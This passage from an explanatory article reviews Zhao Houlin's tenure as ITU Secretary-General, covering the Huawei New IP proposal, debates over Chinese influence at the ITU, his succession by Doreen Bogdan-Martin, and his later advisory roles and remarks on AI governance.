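This is a good reason for the ITU to work with China, given how little it could spend itself, but a weaker reason for saying that the ITU was proud of one member's foreign policy. Chinese state banks often require borrowers to buy from Chinese companies, so the programme also serves China's commercial interests. This is the best-supported charge against Zhao, because the words are his own and he repeated the message for years.

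He also tried to influence China's plans. In 2018 Zhao told ITU News Magazine that he had helped to put ICT among the priorities in the keynote speech at that year's China–Africa summit in Beijing. The summit's action plan mentioned the ITU. He described this alongside his work with the G7 and G20, so he was lobbying rich Western governments for the same cause.

### The New IP proposal

In September 2019 Huawei, with support from China Mobile, China Unicom and a Chinese research academy, asked ITU-T's advisory group to start a project on "New IP". This was a plan for new Internet protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data. *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC* describes the request in an interview published by NANOG, an association of North American network operators. Huawei presented New IP as a way to meet the needs of networks in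 2030, such as holographic calls and very fast responses in emergencies.

The New IP plan became widely known in March 2020, when the Financial Times reported on it. According to Engadget's *China, Huawei propose internet protocol with a built-in killswitch* (2020), which summarised the report, New IP would include a "shut up command" that a central part of the network could use to cut off data going to or from an address. TIA, an American industry association, made a similar case in *New IP Proposal to ITU-T Would Give Governments More Control*. ETNO, which represents European telecom operators, also rejected the plan, and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open Internet, worried that the new protocols would not work with the existing network.

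Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, replied that New IP was "just a purely technical topic", according to CnTechPost's *Huawei rotating chairman* (2020). A less interested defence came from American academics in Internet Governance Project's *About that Chinese reinvention of the internet* (2020). They argued that:

- Huawei had produced a long-range white paper, with no detailed technical specification.
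- No country could impose a new protocol. Even IPv6 had not replaced IPv4 after twenty years.
- Governments would never agree on who should control a central off switch.
- The 60,000 or so existing network operators could already block any address they chose.

The claim about the white paper is incomplete, because Huawei and its partners had also made a formal proposal in September 2019. The practical points are stronger. New IP, like Zhao's 2004 plan for national address blocks, could work only if network operators chose to adopt it. Huawei's proposal reappeared in July 2020 as "Future Vertical Communications Networks", but the ITU never adopted New IP as a standard.

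Zhao had little connection with the proposal. Schaefer and colleagues blamed him because the ITU had provided a forum for it under his leadership, but quoted no statement by him supporting it. ITU members have a right to submit proposals, and the Secretary-General can neither refuse nor approve them. Chaesub Lee, a South Korean, was the TSB's director at the time.

### Standards and staff

Schaefer and Pletka made a broader argument about Chinese influence. They wrote that China submitted 830 technical specifications for wired communications in 2019, more than the next three countries combined. They also said that Beijing had told Chinese companies how to vote in ITU meetings, and that delegates had to take their phones into the voting booth to prove they had obeyed.

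If true, that is a serious abuse by the Chinese government, but the government could have done it under any Secretary-General. Much of their other evidence, about 5G patents and engineers, concerns 3GPP, an industry partnership outside the ITU.

Submitting many proposals does not guarantee many approved standards, because one member's comment can hold up a draft under the AAP. In 2021 China chaired two of ITU-T's eleven study groups, the same number as Japan, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. FDD, another Washington think tank critical of Beijing, reported in *International Telecommunication Union* (2021) that the United States had twice as many Sector Members as China, but worried that American companies compete with one another while Chinese ones act together.

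China also did not have unusual financial power over the ITU. Each state chooses how many units to contribute to the budget. Schaefer and Pletka put China at 20 units, behind Japan and the United States with 30 each, Germany with 25 and France with 21.

Some evidence supports the critics on staffing. Schaefer and Pletka said that Zhao had increased Chinese employment at the ITU. *Staffing the United Nations* (2021), which used decades of UN personnel data, found that Chinese staff numbers rose faster in agencies led by Chinese nationals. But those numbers started low, and the United States and Europe still had far more staff at every level. The faster rise could be due to favouritism or to more Chinese people applying once a compatriot is in charge, and staff totals alone are not enough to tell which.

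There is less evidence that Chinese leaders change what UN agencies do. Arias and Hulvey (2024), in *China's Leadership of IOs*, examined 12,481 projects at 11 UN agencies between 1988 and 2022. They found that after Chinese nationals won the top posts, project benefits shifted little towards China's partners or away from its rivals. In an experiment they ran with staff of international organisations, neither a leader's nationality nor a leader's stated preferences swayed the staff's choice of projects. The results concern projects and cover several agencies together, so they do not show whether Zhao influenced standards.

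Arias and Hulvey found a larger effect on public opinion in a survey experiment in Brazil and France. Chinese leadership of the UN improved China's image among the more sceptical French public but made the UN seem less legitimate. American leadership also made the UN seem less legitimate, which the researchers had not expected.

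## Who succeeded him, and what has he done since?

Zhao had to leave on 31 December 2022 because of the ITU's two-term limit. The trade site Satellite Markets (2018) had called this term his "second, and last" when he won it. By the time he left, he had served two terms in each of three elected posts, and the ITU had no higher office for him to seek. In his farewell letter, which the ITU sent to its members on 16 December 2022, he counted 36 years of service, 24 of them in elected office.

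### The 2022 election

The member states chose his successor in Bucharest on 29 September 2022. Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States beat Rashid Ismailov of Russia in a single round, according to the official result from the ITU (2022). The vote for deputy appears in Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022):

| Post | Candidate | Votes |
|---|---|---|
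| Secretary-General | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (United States) | 139 |
| Secretary-General | Rashid Ismailov (Russia) | 25 |
| Deputy Secretary-General | Tomas Lamanauskas (Lithuania) | 105 |
| Deputy Secretary-General | Chaesub Lee (South Korea) | 59 |
| Deputy Secretary-General | Gisa Fuatai Purcell (Samoa) | 12 |

The ITU recorded 172 states as voting for Secretary-General, eight more than the two candidates' combined votes. Those eight probably cast blank or invalid ballots, since the required majority was 83, which matches a total of 164 valid votes.

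Bogdan-Martin became the first woman to lead the ITU and the first American to do so since 1965. Her career was much like Zhao's. She started at the US government's telecommunications agency in 1989, joined the ITU's development bureau five years later, and from 2008 ran the department for strategic planning and membership while Zhao was deputy head. In 2018 member states elected her director of the development bureau with 95 votes, six more than she needed, according to IP-Watch (2018). She held that post throughout Zhao's second term and then became secretary-general without first serving as deputy, as Zhao had.

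The press treated the election mainly as a contest between the United States and Russia. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, and The Financial Express described the vote as a test of how many countries still sided with Russia. Communications Daily reported that people in the industry had expected Bogdan-Martin to win, but not by so much. The Record's *US candidate defeats Russian rival to head UN tech agency* (2022) reported some anxiety before the vote and noted that the last contested race for the post was in 2006, when Touré beat a German candidate by 95 votes to 60.

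The candidates' countries also disagreed about the Internet. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, writes that the United States and its allies wanted companies, civil society and governments to keep running it together, while Russia and China wanted governments in control. Fiona Alexander managed the US government's handover of its oversight of ICANN, so she is not a neutral observer.

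The result does not show which of these issues mattered most. A state could have voted for Bogdan-Martin because of the war, her views on the Internet or her 28 years at the ITU. The result shows even less about what members thought of Zhao, who was not a candidate. The ballot was secret, so China's own vote is unknown.

### The ITU since he left

Bogdan-Martin won a second term in Doha in November 2026. She received 164 of 173 votes and will serve until the end of 2030, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026). She ran unopposed, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Nine votes did not go to her, compared with two that did not go to Zhao in 2018, but the result was otherwise usual for a sole candidate.

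The other four elected posts went to officials from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. China, which had a national in one of the top five posts for 24 years, will have none in the new team. But Alexander reports that it won seats on two ITU governing bodies, the Council and the Radio Regulations Board, while Russia won seats on neither. The Board's twelve members interpret the treaty on radio frequencies and deal with disputes over them.

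Much of Zhao's programme has continued, including the AI for Good summits. The 2025 summit and a related UN event together drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries, according to the ITU (2025). The ITU's work on AI also has a firmer mandate than it had for most of his time in office. Member states adopted Resolution 214 at his last Plenipotentiary Conference, in Bucharest, and it now guides that work, according to the ITU's *International Telecommunication Union's Contribution to the priority theme*.

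Geneva hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026. Bogdan-Martin said in *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN had moved much faster on AI than on the Internet, which took about a decade to reach a world summit.

Connecting more people remains the ITU's main development aim. Alexander says 26 per cent of the world's population is still offline, down from about a third when Zhao left. She credits Bogdan-Martin with attracting billions of dollars in pledges for new connections, and with a budget surplus that came partly from using AI for translation. The claim about pledges relies on a statement by the US State Department, and the US government had nominated Bogdan-Martin. The pledges also don't show that the networks have been built.

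Alexander also thinks the open fights over Internet governance are fading. ICANN has even joined the ITU's development sector as a member. But states still brought proposals to Doha on Internet identifiers, the security of domain names and the ITU's role in Internet-based networks, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The Internet Society opposed giving the ITU a larger role in managing identifiers, much as the address registries had opposed Zhao's plan in 2004. The conference agreed to work on AI standards for security and interoperability, and on protecting submarine cables and other networks.

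### Later posts and honours

Zhao was 72 when he left Geneva. His known roles since then are honorary or advisory, and none has put him in charge of an organisation's daily work:

| Date | Role or honour | Type |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Honorary chairman, China Institute of Communications | Honorary post |
| November 2024 | Distinguished Contribution Award, World Internet Conference | Award |
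| By May 2025 | Chairman of the advisory committee, World Broadband Association | Advisory post |

The China Institute of Communications is a national professional society founded in 1978. Fudan University, which translates its name as the China Society of Communications, reported on its selection of new fellows in 2023. Zhao's biographies don't describe any duties for his title there.

The World Broadband Association (WBBA) is a lobbying and networking group for companies that build and run fixed broadband networks. It began in 2021 with eight founding members, including Huawei, Nokia, China Telecom and Swisscom, according to Informa Tech, a British research and events business. Informa Tech, which supplies the association's research, online media and events, says the idea grew out of a report by its own research arm. But China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, told China Daily that his company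 had set up the association with Chinese and foreign partners.

The WBBA is legally a Swiss non-profit organisation with its head office in Geneva. Its members probably pay for most of its work. By December 2025 it had 220 members in nearly 50 countries and regions, according to the WBBA (2026). The chairman of its board, Li Zhengmao, is a former president of China Telecom's parent company and former vice-chairman of the China Institute of Communications. The board also includes executives from Huawei, ZTE, Swisscom, Turkcell and operators in several developing countries. The WBBA does not list Zhao among the board members.

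His committee, whose task is to help the association grow and gain influence, met for the first time on 8 May 2025. Members suggested recruiting more companies in Europe and the Americas and finding governments and universities to campaign alongside it for supportive policies (WBBA, 2025). The new members included Brahima Sanou, who had led the ITU's development bureau before Bogdan-Martin. The association was evidently looking for people with contacts in governments and the ITU.

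Zhao spoke at the WBBA's official launch in Beijing in 2022, while he was still Secretary-General, alongside a Chinese vice-minister and the heads of China Telecom and Huawei, according to AAP's *2022 World Broadband Association (WBBA) Official Launch Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022). The head of the ITU often speaks at industry events, and the ITU shared the association's aim of wider broadband access. Still, he later took a post with a group he had endorsed in office, and critics had accused him of favouring the interests of two Chinese companies behind it. There is no evidence that anyone had offered him the post at the time of the launch.

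He gave the welcoming remarks at the WBBA's Shanghai event on 19 June 2025, where Informa Tech listed him as chairman of the advisory committee. The programme for the equivalent event on 25 June 2026 gives only his title at the China Institute of Communications. He may no longer chair the committee, or the organisers may have shortened his description.

The World Internet Conference, which gave him the award, holds a large annual summit in Wuzhen, in eastern China. It became an international organisation in July 2022, headquartered in Beijing. Its founders were the GSMA, which represents mobile operators worldwide, and five Chinese bodies: the national computer emergency response team, the agency that runs the .cn domain, Alibaba, Tencent and a research laboratory. In its first year, the award went to Zhao, six other people and 14 companies.

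This connection also dates from his time at the ITU. According to China Daily, he sent a video message to the organisation's opening ceremony in 2022, praising its commitment to "building a community with a shared future in cyberspace". That phrase is a Chinese government policy slogan. The wording may be the host's rather than Zhao's, but the message resembles his earlier praise for the Belt and Road Initiative.

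### What he has said about AI

Zhao has spoken about AI several times since leaving the ITU, mostly at events run by Chinese organisations. Only the hosts' summaries of these remarks are available, so the emphasis and some of the wording may be theirs.

The first came at the Wuzhen summit of 19 to 22 November 2024, where AI was the main theme (Wang, 2024, *Wuzhen Internet Summit Focuses on AI*). Zhao said AI was developing quickly and people were paying more attention to its uses and ethics. He thought balancing innovation with stronger regulation would require different sectors to work together. The China Daily summary does not record which rules he wanted or who should enforce them.

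He went into more detail on 4 March 2025, at a World Internet Conference forum on computing power during the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. China Daily (2025) summarised him as arguing that the ethics of development mattered more than the choice of technology, and that including more people mattered more than reaching the highest computing speeds. He pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose recent model had achieved world-class performance at low cost.

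Zhao made several proposals in Barcelona:

- Research institutes, companies and governments should share data and distribute computing resources more efficiently.
- The industry should use greener computing, because unregulated growth would waste resources and energy and could hold back progress in the long run.
- Small firms and developing countries should get more help to use computing power, which he called a public good.

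By calling computing power a public good in the last proposal, Zhao probably meant that governments should treat it as basic infrastructure, like roads or electricity, and make it affordable. Economists use the term more narrowly, for things like lighthouses that nobody can be stopped from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Computing power doesn't fit that definition, because a chip running one job is not free for another and its owner can refuse access. Making it affordable would be expensive, and the summary includes no way to pay for it. Zhao had faced the same difficulty over networks at the ITU.

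Zhao also said that he launched the AI for Good summit because António Guterres had stressed AI and cybersecurity early in his time as UN Secretary-General. This is possible, since Guterres took office in January 2017 and the first summit opened that June. But five months is a short time to organise such an event, so some of the planning may have started earlier.

At the 2025 Wuzhen summit, Zhao said that 2.6 billion people were still offline and praised a youth leadership programme that had reached 120 countries, according to China Daily (2025).

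On 11 November 2025, Zhao visited a new research centre on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. The centre had opened that July during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council. Zhao reviewed the ITU's work on AI and argued that governments, companies and others should work together within the UN to govern it, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Former ITU Secretary-General Mr. Zhao Houlin Visits the Center for Symposium* (2025). He and his hosts agreed that UN bodies should coordinate their work on AI better and pay full attention to the needs of developing countries.

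His position resembles the division of labour between governments and companies that he proposed for the Internet in 2005. It doesn't specify who would decide when the two disagree. This matters to the companies and civil society groups he hoped to bring in, because member states normally have the final vote in the UN.
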